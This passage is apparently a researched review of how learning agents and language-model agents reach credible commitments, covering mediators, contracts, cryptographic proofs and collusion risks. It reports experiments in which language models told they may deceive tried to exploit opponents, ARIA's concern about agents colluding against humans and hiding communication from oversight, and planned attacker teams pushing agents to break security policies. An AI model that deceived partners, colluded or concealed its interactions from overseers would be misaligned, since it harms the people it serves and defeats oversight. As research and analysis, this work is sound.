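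A principal wouldn't gain by replacing such a Q-learner with an agent that always defects. With g = 1.8 and ε = 0.1, the partner would learn to defect too, and the replacement agent would average $2.09 instead of about $3.50. But principals have many other options. In Carissimo and colleagues' pricing study, designers who could choose among 1,000 settings ended up with prices only slightly above the competitive level.

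Critics of such simulations argue that the cooperation may be an artefact of how learning stops, because exploration usually fades away. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, kept exploration constant and let each agent remember the previous round. Three pairs of matching strategies can then be equilibria: both agents always defect, both cooperate only after a round of mutual cooperation, or both play "win-stay, lose-shift", which means cooperating if the two made the same move in the previous round and defecting otherwise.

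Exploration keeps moving the agents from one pair of strategies to another, so Meylahn and Schäfer measured how much time the agents spent in each pair. A pair tends to last longer if the preferred action is clearly better than the alternative, because random errors in the estimates are then less likely to make the alternative look better. The investment game with g = 1.8 and a discount factor of 0.9 illustrates this if we ignore exploration. When both agents always defect, an agent that cooperates once loses $0.20. Under win-stay, lose-shift, an agent that defects once gains $0.20 immediately, but both agents defect in the next round, which costs it 0.9 × $1.60 = $1.44. Its net loss is $1.24, so noise is less likely to disrupt cooperation than defection.

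With the usual Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, by contrast, a player who defects gains 1 point immediately and loses only 0.9 in the next round, so win-stay, lose-shift isn't an equilibrium. Meylahn and Schäfer turned their comparison into a rule for predicting when defection would fail to dominate. In simulations, the rule had F1 scores of 0.85 to 0.95, on a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect. The simulated agents also shared a learning rate and an exploration rate, and each saw the other's last move.

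### Agents that predict themselves

Agents can cooperate even in a single encounter if each treats its own choice as evidence about its partner's. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that predict their own actions along with everything else around them. These "embedded" agents form beliefs about whole universes that contain both themselves and their partners, whereas ordinary reinforcement learners treat their policy as separate from the world. When an embedded agent learns something about itself, it can therefore change what it expects from its partner.

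Suppose an agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma believes that its partner will make the same choice as it does with probability p. Its expected payoffs are

cooperate: p × (−1) + (1 − p) × (−3) = −3 + 2p

defect: p × (−2) + (1 − p) × 0 = −2p

Cooperation is better if p is greater than 3/4. Two exact copies would have p = 1, so they would cooperate. This is evidential reasoning, in which an agent chooses the action that would be the best news about the world. An agent using causal reasoning counts only the effects of its action. It would defect even against a copy, because its choice doesn't cause the copy's choice.

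Meulemans and colleagues proved that embedded agents approach a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is the best given its beliefs, including beliefs about how similar the other agents are to it. The proof requires a "grain of truth", meaning that each agent must consider the true universe possible. They met this condition by constructing an idealised agent that considers every computable universe and gives simpler ones more weight. A universe with similar agents takes less information to describe, so this agent expects some similarity from the start.

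In this theory, similarity replaces a commitment device. Similarity can come from a common origin, such as two agents built on the same base model, or from separate agents finding the same solution. But firm A's agent needs good grounds for its estimate of p. If A's agent puts p at 0.9 and B's agent reasons causally, A's agent cooperates, B's defects, and A gets −3.

### Four mechanisms and six language models

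In other experiments, researchers supply the infrastructure and measure how agents use it. In those described below, the researchers' software carried out every agreement exactly as written. These experiments therefore test whether agents can use a device that works perfectly, but not whether rival firms could build one.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four mechanisms. With repetition, the same players meet again. With reputation, players meet new partners and see how those partners behaved before. Mediation lets players hand their decision to a third party whose plan is public. Contracts transfer payoffs between players depending on what they do.

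Their Theorem 1 covers all four. Take a game with a Nash equilibrium s* and another combination of actions a that every player prefers:

uᵢ(a) > uᵢ(s*) for every player i

The players can then obtain the payoffs of a in a subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning that each player's plan is a best reply at every point, even after someone has deviated. Mediation and contracts always make this possible. Repetition does too if another round is likely enough, and so does reputation if players see the records of both their partner and their partner's former partners. If they see only their partner's record, the theorem guarantees an ordinary Nash equilibrium. In each case, the proof has everyone play a until somebody deviates, and s* after that.

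With the usual Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, a contract could make a lone defector pay its partner 2 points. The defector then gets −2 and its partner −1, so each player does better by cooperating whatever the other does. A mediator could cooperate on behalf of both players if both delegate, and defect on behalf of a player who delegates alone. But the theorem doesn't rule out bad equilibria, such as one where everyone refuses every contract and defects.

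The experiment used the Prisoner's Dilemma and three other games with a similar conflict: a public goods game, a trust game and the Traveler's Dilemma, in which each of two players gains by undercutting the other's price. Six language models, each instructed to maximise its own points, made more than 50,000 decisions. For mediation and contracts, each player drafted a proposal, the players voted, and the winning proposal applied. The scores below run from 0, if everyone defects, to 1, if everyone cooperates.

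| Mechanism | Mean score | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |
| Reputation: partner's own record | 0.321 | Not calculated |
| Reputation: also the records of former partners | 0.227 | Not calculated |

Without a mechanism, only the oldest model, GPT-4o, cooperated regularly. The ranking of repetition and mediation is uncertain because their scores have margins of error of 0.14 and 0.08. The models also shared the gains unevenly. With contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.138, more than it would have got if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.557 because it was sometimes too generous to models that defected.

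For the last column, Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which each model's behaviour stayed fixed but models that earned more became more common over 1,000 steps. Without a mechanism, GPT-4o died out, and the little cooperation there was disappeared with it. With a mechanism, the models that used it poorly, mainly GPT-4o and the small Qwen model, became less common, and those that remained cooperated almost all the time.

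The results for repetition are the hardest to reconcile with the claim that agents need agreed infrastructure. Repetition requires no mediator, enforceable contract or shared coin, yet it secured more than half the possible gains, and nearly all of them after selection. But it works only if the same partners keep meeting and can see each other's past actions.

Reputation did much worse when partners changed. The models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record, and they defected 80% to 100% of the time against one that had defected. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that contracts and mediators are easier to understand, because a contract states the new incentives and a mediator reduces the decision to whether to delegate. A partner's history needs interpretation, and the players had no way to agree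 on one. For example, one player might punish a defection that another regards as fair punishment of a known defector.

These scores are for particular versions of each mechanism. The vote, for example, already solves part of the coordination problem by leaving the players with one contract instead of several competing ones. *FRP-38*, an earlier project by the blockchain research group Flashbots, gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 2 ready-made contracts, which helped most in simple games. In a game about harvesting apples, GPT-4 sometimes agreed to limits that later led to penalties for it.

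### Similarity scores

The idea that similar agents can cooperate has also been tested on language models. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told each of nine models how similar it was to its partner, on a scale from 0% to 100%, before a single Prisoner's Dilemma.

Six of the nine models defected at 0%, cooperated more as the score rose, and always cooperated once it reached a level between 60% and 80%. Of the other three, GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score, usually because it treated its partner's choice as independent of its own. GPT-4o chose more or less at random. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but never at 100%.

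The point at which a model should switch to cooperating depends on what it expects a dissimilar partner to do. If a dissimilar partner does the opposite of what the model does, cooperation is the better choice when the chance of a matching choice is above 75%, as in the calculation for embedded agents. Most of the models that reasoned about this assumed that such a partner would defect, which lowers the threshold to 50%. Kundu and colleagues use a similar idea in a new equilibrium concept, where a player considering a change of strategy expects each partner to make the same change with probability b and otherwise to stay put. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, switching from mutual cooperation to defection then yields −2b instead of −1, and switching from mutual defection to cooperation yields −3 + 2b instead of −2. When b is above one half, the first switch makes the player worse off and the second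 makes it better off, so mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium.

This works only if the score helps predict how the partner will act, and the models were poor at judging whether it did. They behaved in much the same way whether the score supposedly came from tests of moral reasoning, scientific knowledge or personality. Some also responded to scores based on random coin tosses. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 generally treated these scores as noise, and even they cooperated in about 25% and 67% of cases, respectively, when the score was 100%.

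Kundu and colleagues then calculated real similarity scores for pairs of models. In one method, the score was usually the share of test questions that both models answered the same way. In the other, each model read its partner's answers and reasoning and judged the similarity itself. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved when they played using these scores.

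| Questions behind the score | Matching answers | Models' own judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Expert knowledge (Humanity's Last Exam) | 0.02 | 0.62 |
| Decision theory | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| Personality | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Moral choices | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The models gave widely different answers to the expert questions, but they still judged themselves similar and mostly cooperated. High similarity scores therefore led to cooperation even where the evidence for similarity was weak. A partner that defects whatever the score, such as GPT 5.4 mini, could exploit this.

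At its best, similarity did about as well as contracts and mediation did in *CoopEval*. But the comparison favours similarity, because the similarity results come only from the Prisoner's Dilemma, the game in which *CoopEval*'s models did best. Kundu and colleagues also found that similarity supported much less cooperation in groups of more than two.

### Language models that read each other's programs

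Program equilibrium requires players to understand one another's code, and language models can now do this fairly well. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) asked models to predict whether each of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88% of the time when the programs' names gave no clue to their behaviour, and 84% of the time when random strings replaced every name in the code. Models were less accurate when a program's choices involved randomness.

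If the errors were equally likely for cooperators and defectors, 88% accuracy would be enough for a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma, where the chance of catching a defector has to exceed the chance of accusing a cooperator by more than 50 percentage points. But nobody wrote these programs to mislead a language model. The test also doesn't cover how a program would treat a partner that defects, so it can't distinguish tit-for-tat from a program that always cooperates.

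In a second experiment, copies of the Kimi K2 model wrote programs to play against each other. Each pair met ten times, for ten rounds each time. Before writing a new program, a model could study its opponent's previous one, and the finished program received the opponent's current code as an input. Some models were told only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some that they were free to deceive.

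The deceptive models often tried to exploit their opponents but gained little by it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, simulated selection could lead to a population of either honest or deceptive models, depending on where it started. In the Coin Game, the plain payoff maximisers took over.

The programs used the opponent's code mostly in the first meeting. After that, they relied mainly on the history of play, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma they became simpler and closer to tit-for-tat. Much of the cooperation may therefore come from repetition. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that they assumed perfect transparency. In the experiment each program did determine its author's moves, but two firms would have to prove this to each other.

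*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu et al., 2025) represents each agent's policy as readable code rather than a neural network, because another agent can't interpret a network's weights and different weights can produce the same behaviour. A language model writes the code and revises it in response to the other agents' code. The method worked in several coordination games and a cooperative foraging task. Players in these games have much more to gain from coordinating than from exploiting each other, so the results provide little evidence on whether reading code protects an agent from a partner that tries to cheat.

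### Learning to propose and accept commitments

Agents can also learn when to make binding commitments. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) adds two stages to each round of a game.

1. Each agent proposes an action for itself.
2. Each agent sees all the proposals and accepts or rejects the whole plan.
3. If everyone accepts, the environment carries out the plan. Otherwise, each agent acts freely.

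A plan takes effect only once everyone has accepted the same one, which avoids the circularity of two agents each promising to match the other's action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that rejects mutual cooperation gets −2 instead of −1, because both agents then defect. Proposing and accepting cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, although mutual defection is also an equilibrium.

In Zhu and colleagues' training method, each agent accounts for how its proposal will affect its partner's decision to accept. With the usual Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, the agents learned to propose and accept mutual cooperation almost every time, and to defect when no plan was in force. They also learned this when they had to estimate each other's policies from behaviour, though less steadily. Independent learners without commitments ended up in mutual defection.

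Learners that could offer each other payments failed to find a contract that both would accept. Contracts did best in *CoopEval*, where the agents were language models that could write a sensible contract from a description of the game. How well a mechanism works therefore depends partly on whether the agents can design the agreement it needs.

One variant of the method also penalises an agent during training for proposals that would leave any player worse off than they would be with no plan. With this penalty, groups of up to ten agents in a public goods game agreed on a plan more than 99% of the time. The penalty makes an agent's training depend on the other players' payoffs, so a principal that adopts it accepts a small shared norm as well as the protocol.

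In another of the games, each player gets 0 if both make the same move. If their moves differ, one player gets 2 and the other gets −1. No plan for a single round benefits both players, but agents that could commit to several rounds at once learned to take turns, which gives each an average of 0.5 per round. The plans covered only actions, so the agents never had to commit to a learning algorithm or check a partner's.

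An agent that accepts a plan in these experiments cannot break it. Suppose instead that an attempt to defect after accepting succeeded with probability q, and that the environment otherwise carried out the plan without penalty. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that tried this against an honest partner would average −(1 − q), which is better than the −1 from keeping to the plan for any q above zero. If both agents tried, each would average −1 − q. If the environment blocked 90% of attempts, each would therefore average −1.1, much closer to the −1 of full cooperation than to the −2 of mutual defection.

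## Design choices and the trust each one requires

In the experiments on contracts and voluntary commitments, the researchers' own software carried out every agreement, and the researchers had nothing to gain by tampering with it. Two firms would need someone to run that software, and tampering might benefit the operator a good deal.

### Operators with a stake in the game

A platform, a state agency, a federation or a blockchain could run the device. A platform such as an online marketplace could start soonest because it already handles its users' messages and payments. *Programme Thesis Scaling Trust* (2026), from the UK public research funder ARIA (Advanced Research and Invention Agency), argues against relying on a platform. It warns that a shared platform would control identity, rules and fees and could see everything the agents do. ARIA wants agents to find each other, negotiate and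 check commitments directly.

*Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) argues that a good reputation doesn't guarantee honest mediation, and cites the US government's case against Google over its advertising auctions. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so an auctioneer can cheat by inventing a bid. If the real bids are 100 and 60, the winner should pay 60, but an auctioneer who has seen both can add a false bid of 99 and collect 99.

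A state agency would have less to gain from two firms' warehouse deal, and NIST's random beacon shows that an agency can run such a service. But a foreign firm may doubt the agency's neutrality. A federation like the one behind drand protects against a single dishonest member, as long as its members are independent.

A blockchain can run a contract as written without one company in charge, but someone still has to decide which messages go into each block and in what order. Sun and colleagues describe how the block producers who do this see other people's commitments before they take effect, simulate the results, and insert their own transactions just before or after. For instance, if a large order is about to push up a price, the producer can buy first and sell straight afterwards. The profit available from this control is called maximal extractable value (MEV).

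The meeting example shows how valuable the order of messages can be. Slot 1 is worth 3 to one principal and 1 to the other, and slot 2 reverses these values. Suppose a blockchain contract lets whichever assistant registers first choose the slot. Each principal would then pay up to 2 to be first. If both bid 2, the block producer collects 2 and each principal ends up with 1, whereas a coin toss would have given each an average of 2 without any payment.

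The principals can avoid this auction by writing the coin toss into the contract, so that the order no longer matters. If they must submit competing claims, they can seal them, as in Blum's coin toss, and open them together. The producer can't read sealed claims but can still leave one out. Sun and colleagues also expect an agent to try flooding the network so that the mediator receives only that agent's commitment.

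Mediators can also take bribes. Sun and colleagues adapt an example in which two cars meet at a junction and a device tells each car what to do.

| Car 1 | Car 2 | Probability | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Stop | 1/3 | 7, 2 |
| Stop | Fast | 1/3 | 2, 7 |
| Stop | Caution | 1/6 | 2, 6 |
| Caution | Stop | 1/6 | 6, 2 |

Each car averages about 4.33 if both obey the mediator. If car 2's owner bribes the mediator to pick the second row, car 2 gets 7, so the owner could pay a bribe of 2 and still gain. Car 1's owner can't prove the bribe from one draw, because an honest mediator would pick that row a third of the time. Ten such draws in a row would be much more suspicious, since an honest mediator would produce them about once in 59,000 attempts. A corrupt mediator would therefore do better to cheat only occasionally. A public beacon would remove this opportunity, at least where both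 cars may see the whole draw.

The same problem arises when a mediator vouches for learning algorithms. LOLA agents need to know their partner's parameters, which firms may not want to reveal to each other. The firms could show them to a mediator instead, but Sun and colleagues point out that the mediator could take a bribe to misreport them, and that no single agent would have evidence of the fraud. The agents might then go back to guessing each other's parameters from behaviour and lose part of the gain from cooperating.

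Most of this evidence comes from financial markets where the participants are often anonymous and the sums are large. Named organisations bound by a contract may behave better. Sun and colleagues work mainly for organisations that build or invest in blockchains, and they favour more research on decentralised devices. Their account of how block producers cheat is therefore more credible, since it counts against their own side.

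### Proof or penalty

The firms can try to make cheating impossible by requiring a cryptographic proof of each step, or they can watch for it and fine whoever they catch. Sun and colleagues found that systems in use in 2023 mostly relied on fines because proofs required too much computation. Proofs of inference have since become practical for some large models, but proofs of training remain slow.

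Forfeiting a deposit deters cheating only if the deposit, multiplied by the chance of detection, exceeds the gain from cheating, and that gain varies between deals. Suppose a cheat could steal 10 points in each of 999 deals and 100,000 points in one other. Even with perfect detection, a deposit of 1,000 points doesn't deter the large theft, because the cheat still profits by 99,000. The deposit prevents 99.9% of the thefts but only about 9% of the losses. A firm that judged the system by how often its partners cheated would think it worked very well until the large theft occurred.

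Sun and colleagues report that in April 2023 a block producer on the Ethereum blockchain exploited this kind of imbalance and caused a loss of $20 million. Block producers at the time put up a deposit of 32 ether, worth less than $60,000.

The deposit could rise with the size of the deal, but then the firms would have to tie up a lot of money for a rare event. If the deal can be divided, they could also split it into smaller ones, for example by paying for each shipment as it arrives. ARIA suggests matching the method to the stakes, with secure hardware for low-value deals now and cryptographic proofs for high-value deals where the computation is light or the parties can bear the cost. This seems sensible for agents that make thousands of routine decisions and a few important ones, although somebody has to recognise the important ones in advance.

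Proofs of computation don't show whether the inputs were true. In the last two rows of the junction game, either car would gain 1 by going fast while the other obeyed. Sun and colleagues suggest that both owners commit to destroy more than 1 if their car disobeys. But if a car's sensors misread "caution" as "fast", either by accident or because the owner arranged it, the car would still be running exactly the agreed program, and a proof of the computation would be valid.

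Kleppmann (2026), in *Announcing the Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI)*, anticipates the objection that cryptography can only relate one number to another. The new centre aims to tie data to its sources, so that a claim about a factory rests on signed records from the factory. The simplest version for learning agents is for both firms to sign the record of each encounter as it happens. This prevents either firm from training on a history it invented alone, but the two can still collude to sign a false record.

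### How much to disclose

CCTI's *Trust infrastructure for AI agents* describes a manufacturer's agent looking for a supplier. A supplier's agent says that the supplier meets the specification, has a small carbon footprint and is financially sound, but the records behind these claims are confidential. Today human auditors check such claims, which CCTI considers too slow and expensive for agents that negotiate in large numbers. CCTI hypothesises that zero-knowledge proofs would let the two agents reach agreements they otherwise couldn't. The centre is new and hasn't yet tested this.

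A zero-knowledge proof hides the records but reveals the answer to the question, and enough answers can reveal what the records contain. Suppose the supplier's lowest acceptable price is a whole number between 1 and 1,000. If its agent will prove whether the price is above or below any figure the buyer names, the buyer can find the price with ten questions, because each answer halves the range. An agent therefore needs a limit on what it will prove.

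A firm can be harmed by truthfully answering a partner's reasonable question about its learning algorithm. If it proves that its agent uses a common no-regret method, it keeps the agent's weights secret, but Deng and colleagues' results show that it also tells its partner how to exploit the agent. The firms have roughly four options.

| What firm B reveals | What A can check | Main risk to B |
|---|---|---|
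| All code and weights | Almost anything, by running the agent | A copies or exploits the agent |
| The learning rule, with hidden weights | That B's agent follows the rule | A steers what the agent learns |
| Only selected properties of the rule | Those properties | A asks for one property too many |
| Everything, but only to an auditor | What the auditor reports | The auditor leaks secrets or takes a bribe |

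The third option looks the most promising in principle. A needs to know that B's agent will cooperate with cooperators and how it will respond to a defection, but not how fast it learns or what it believes about the market. However, such properties are hard to prove for a neural network, so in practice the choice may often be between revealing the rule and hiring an auditor.

ARIA also hopes for "verifiable forgetting", in which an agent proves that it has deleted what it was shown. One of its examples is a lender that checks someone's financial history and then erases it. An ordinary computer can copy a file without leaving a trace, so the proof is believable only if the data stayed inside a protected program that both sides had inspected. The person then has to trust the hardware that protects the program instead of the lender.

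### Changing a commitment

A firm that can cancel its commitment at any moment is not committed, because it could honour the agreement through many small deals and withdraw just before a large one. But a commitment that nobody can change is also dangerous, since somebody may find a fault in the learning algorithm, the law may change, or a thief may obtain the agent's signing key.

One compromise is a notice period during which both agents remain bound. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a sudden withdrawal lets B defect against a cooperator and get 0 instead of −1, while A gets −3. If B has to give notice, A's agent knows when the commitment ends and can also defect from then on. B then gets −2 instead of −1, so it has no reason to leave. But the notice has to last as long as A is exposed. Thirty days' notice would not protect a firm that has built a warehouse and needs two years to recover the cost.

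A learning agent's weights change constantly under the agreed rule, but the commitment is updated only when the rule itself is replaced. The new rule inherits weights that the old one produced, so before the change B might train its agent in a way that turns out badly for A under the new rule. A could ask to test the new rule with the inherited weights before agreeing, or insist that both agents restart from an earlier set of weights.

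Mutual consent is the safest condition for replacing a rule, but it gives each firm a veto. If B's agent has a fault that benefits A, A may be slow to approve the repair. The firms could instead let an outside committee approve urgent changes, but the committee would then be another operator that someone could gain by bribing.

A contract can grant a broader right to stop an agent than to replace it. Suppose either firm may halt both agents at once, and they then fall back on a safe arrangement, such as slot 3 in the meeting example. B can then limit the damage from a stolen key but can't substitute a more aggressive agent. The contract should settle existing debts before the halt takes effect, because otherwise a firm could avoid a payment by halting the agents when it fell due.

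### When only some agents join

A commitment device may have to work in a market where many agents never join. Shah and Marden's stubborn player shows that a single outsider can spoil the result for everyone else, but an agent can also profit from staying outside without disrupting anything.

Suppose each of ten firms can spend 1 point on a shared network, and every point spent gives 0.3 to each of the ten. If k firms sign a contract to contribute, each member gets 0.3k − 1 and each outsider gets 0.3k. If three firms sign, each of them loses, and if four sign, each gains slightly. Suppose also that the contract takes effect only once a minimum number of firms have signed.

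| Minimum number of members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 8 |
| 8 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 16 |
| 10 | 2.0 | No outsiders | 20 |

With a minimum of four, a fifth firm has no reason to join, because its payoff would fall from 1.2 to 0.5. None of the four wants to leave, because the contract would lapse and everybody would get zero. The arrangement is therefore stable with six firms outside it. A minimum of ten gives the best result, but a single firm that refuses or misses the invitation prevents the other nine from going ahead. A minimum of eight allows for two refusals, but the firms then compete to be the two that refuse.

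The members could instead deny outsiders the benefit. If only members could use the network, every firm would want to join once four others had. The Cooperative AI Foundation's curriculum describes a similar idea, in which agents shun anyone without valid identity documents. Exclusion gives whoever controls membership a good deal of power over smaller rivals, and it doesn't work for benefits that nobody can withhold, such as cleaner air.

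A minimum membership requirement also relies on firms being able to count how many distinct members have joined. Sun and colleagues point out that software agents are more prone than people to Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as many, and they consider identity checks impractical. A firm could register eight agents under different names and announce that the contract had enough members.

### Harm to outsiders

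Some agreements help their members by hurting outsiders. Suppose two sellers offer goods that cost 10 per unit to supply. Customers buy 100 units at a price of 10, and 80 at a price of 14. If the sellers' agents commit to 14, the firms together gain 320. The customers who still buy pay 320 more in total, and those who stop buying lose about 40. This contract would count as an improvement under every welfare function described earlier if the function included only the two firms' payoffs.

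Cartels have traditionally struggled because members can secretly undercut one another and can't ask a court to enforce an illegal agreement. This infrastructure solves both problems, since verification exposes secret discounts and self-executing contracts remove the need for a court. A shared random device could also decide whose turn it is to win a contract, in a pattern that an investigator would find hard to recognise.

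ARIA lists the danger that agents with cryptographic skills might "collude and cartelise against humans". In the same document, it includes hidden communication, which conceals the nature of an interaction from oversight, among the new abilities of AI agents that it is interested in. The two are compatible because detecting concealment requires studying it, but openly published tools will be available to cartels as well as to their investigators. ARIA plans to release work after 60 days by default, with delays for vulnerabilities, and to set up an oversight board for its competitions with members from academia, industry and civil society.

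The most direct way to prevent collusion is to limit what agents may commit to. A contract could accept commitments about warehouse space and reject any about prices. This helps but doesn't fully prevent collusion, because two sellers that jointly commit to hold less stock will also raise the price.

Another reply is to include the outsiders in the negotiation. In one of ARIA's examples, a delivery vehicle's agent pays the agents of residents of a quiet street before it enters. They become parties to the deal instead of merely being harmed by it. Shoppers could in principle have agents in the sellers' negotiations too, though it isn't obvious who would appoint those agents or how they would represent people who hadn't yet bought anything.

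Audits are probably the most practical safeguard, and the choice of auditor matters more than the technology. The contracting firms can't audit each other for collusion, because if they were colluding, both would want to hide it. An auditor they pay has a weaker incentive to do the same. A competition authority has the right interests and legal powers. The firms could encrypt their agents' records for the authority to read and split the key among several bodies, which would make leaks and casual surveillance harder. ARIA itself worries that making more of the world verifiable could lead to new surveillance.

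The operator could also publish a "mechanism card", like the model cards developers publish for AI models. It could state who belongs to the arrangement, which actions the members can bind, what information they exchange, where the random values come from, who can change the rules and who may inspect the records. A cartel would have good reason to make its card misleading. The card would be more useful if it included the hash of the contract, so that an auditor could compare the description with the program that is running.

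None of these measures would stop sellers who can collude without a contract. Luo and colleagues found equilibria with collusive prices among pretrained pricing agents that had made no agreement. Restrictions on shared infrastructure would therefore block only one route to collusion. Verification might help prevent collusion without an agreement if an authority required sellers to prove that their pricing algorithms met certain conditions.

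### Cryptography that may need replacing

Users of the device also have to trust the mathematics behind it, whoever operates it. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies have not named the algorithms or published their methods. They reported the findings to the US government and described them as no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, the newer US methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies will move their systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

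Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor the government has said whether the flaws break the affected standards or only weaken the assumptions behind them. Firms that rely on commitments and proofs therefore don't know which part is faulty and can't simply replace it.

In late November Anthropic released a quantum attack on structured lattices, which underlie two of the newer standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of outside cryptographers, found that the attack needs vastly more computation to break the current standards than earlier attacks, which were already impractical. The attack matters because the computation it needs grows more slowly than expected as the systems get larger in one respect,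 and the group expects the attack to improve. The group still recommends moving to the new standards, while also combining methods that rest on different mathematics and building systems in which users can quickly replace a single method.

A failure would have different consequences for each component of the infrastructure.

| What fails | What a cheat could do | What replacement can repair |
|---|---|---|
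| Signatures behind a random beacon | Compute values early or forge them | Future draws only |
| The hash in a commitment | Substitute another algorithm that fits the same hash | Nothing, unless the parties made a new commitment in time |
| Signatures on attestations | Claim to run code that it doesn't run | Future statements only |
| Encryption or hiding in a proof | Read a partner's weights or data | Future messages, but not those that somebody has stored |

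Combining two methods protects against forgery. If a contract requires two signatures based on different mathematics, a forger has to break both. Adding the outputs of two randomness beacons gives an unpredictable total as long as one beacon is sound and neither operator can see the other's value before fixing its own. For secrecy, the effect depends on how the methods are combined. A message encrypted twice, with one layer inside the other, is protected until both layers fail. But if a firm publishes two separate zero-knowledge proofs about the same weights, a leak in either proof exposes the weights.

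Timing matters most for commitments, because B has to publish a new hash of the same algorithm, and prove that the two match, while the old hash is still sound. If B waits until somebody has broken the old hash, A can't tell whether the new commitment covers the original algorithm or a substitute. The contract also has to specify who can order a replacement. If B could do so alone, it might choose a method it knew how to break. If both firms had to agree, the one that benefited from a weakness could delay. They could instead follow a public standards body, but that would bring a state agency back into an arrangement that may have been designed to avoid one.

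The US National Security Agency made a similar point in an advisory on government systems three days before the joint statement. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the advisory treated the ability to replace cryptography as no less important than its strength, because equipment bought today may use the same methods for years. An agreement between learning agents could easily last as long. The episode also shows that an AI developer may know about a weakness before its trading partners do. For some time, two companies and one government had information that would have helped them judge, and perhaps defeat, other people's commitments.

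### What is being built

The largest public effort on these problems is ARIA's Scaling Trust programme, which has nearly £50 million to fund open-source tools, fundamental research and an "Arena" for competitions between agents. According to the programme's overview page, its director, Alex Obadia, co-founded Flashbots, a company that developed around MEV. Sun and a co-author worked there when they wrote their 2023 paper. The programme therefore draws on direct experience of strategic operators, and may also reflect the MEV industry's preference for decentralised solutions.

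The tools are meant to cover a whole negotiation. An agent would turn its user's vague wishes into a security policy, agree a joint policy with other agents, choose or design a protocol to carry it out, and report back in a form the user can check. ARIA expects to concentrate on the two middle steps. It wants protocol designers on a scale from assistants that advise a human up to "security researchers" that invent new cryptography by themselves. The companies' announcement in December suggests that models already do some of the work at the top of this scale, at least in finding weaknesses.

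One of the funded projects, CCTI, has an initial grant of £2.4 million. It brings together the University of Cambridge, the SINE Foundation, the research group Ink & Switch and a startup called Light Squares.

Standards for agent identity are developing separately. Davide Crapis, another of Sun's co-authors, co-wrote *ERC-8004*, a draft standard for Ethereum from August 2025. It proposes three public registries. The first gives each agent a permanent identifier, the second collects feedback from those who have dealt with it, and the third records checks of its work. A checker might repeat the work with a deposit at stake, verify a cryptographic proof or rely on secure hardware, so the standard leaves the choice between proof and penalty to users. An entry shows which account controls an agent but not who owns the account, so one firm can still register many agents and have them give one another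 good feedback unless another institution links accounts to legal persons.

Of the parts of ARIA's *Scaling Trust*, the Arena could provide the most evidence on whether such tools withstand attack. Agents will score points for completing assigned tasks and for following assigned security policies. Separate attacking teams will try only to make other agents break their policies, and ARIA plans to enter its own attacker. According to the *Scaling Trust* funding page, the launch has moved from the third quarter of 2026 to early 2027. ARIA is building the Arena with Andon Labs, BT6 and Amodo Design, and an initial specification is available for comment.

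The scoring described so far measures whether an agent keeps its user's secrets and completes its task. It doesn't directly measure whether two agents with conflicting interests reach a fair outcome, or whether their agreement harms anyone else. ARIA dropped "AI Game Theory" as a core pillar of its research agenda in February 2026, although it still wants to know when credible commitments and access to another agent's code make better outcomes possible.
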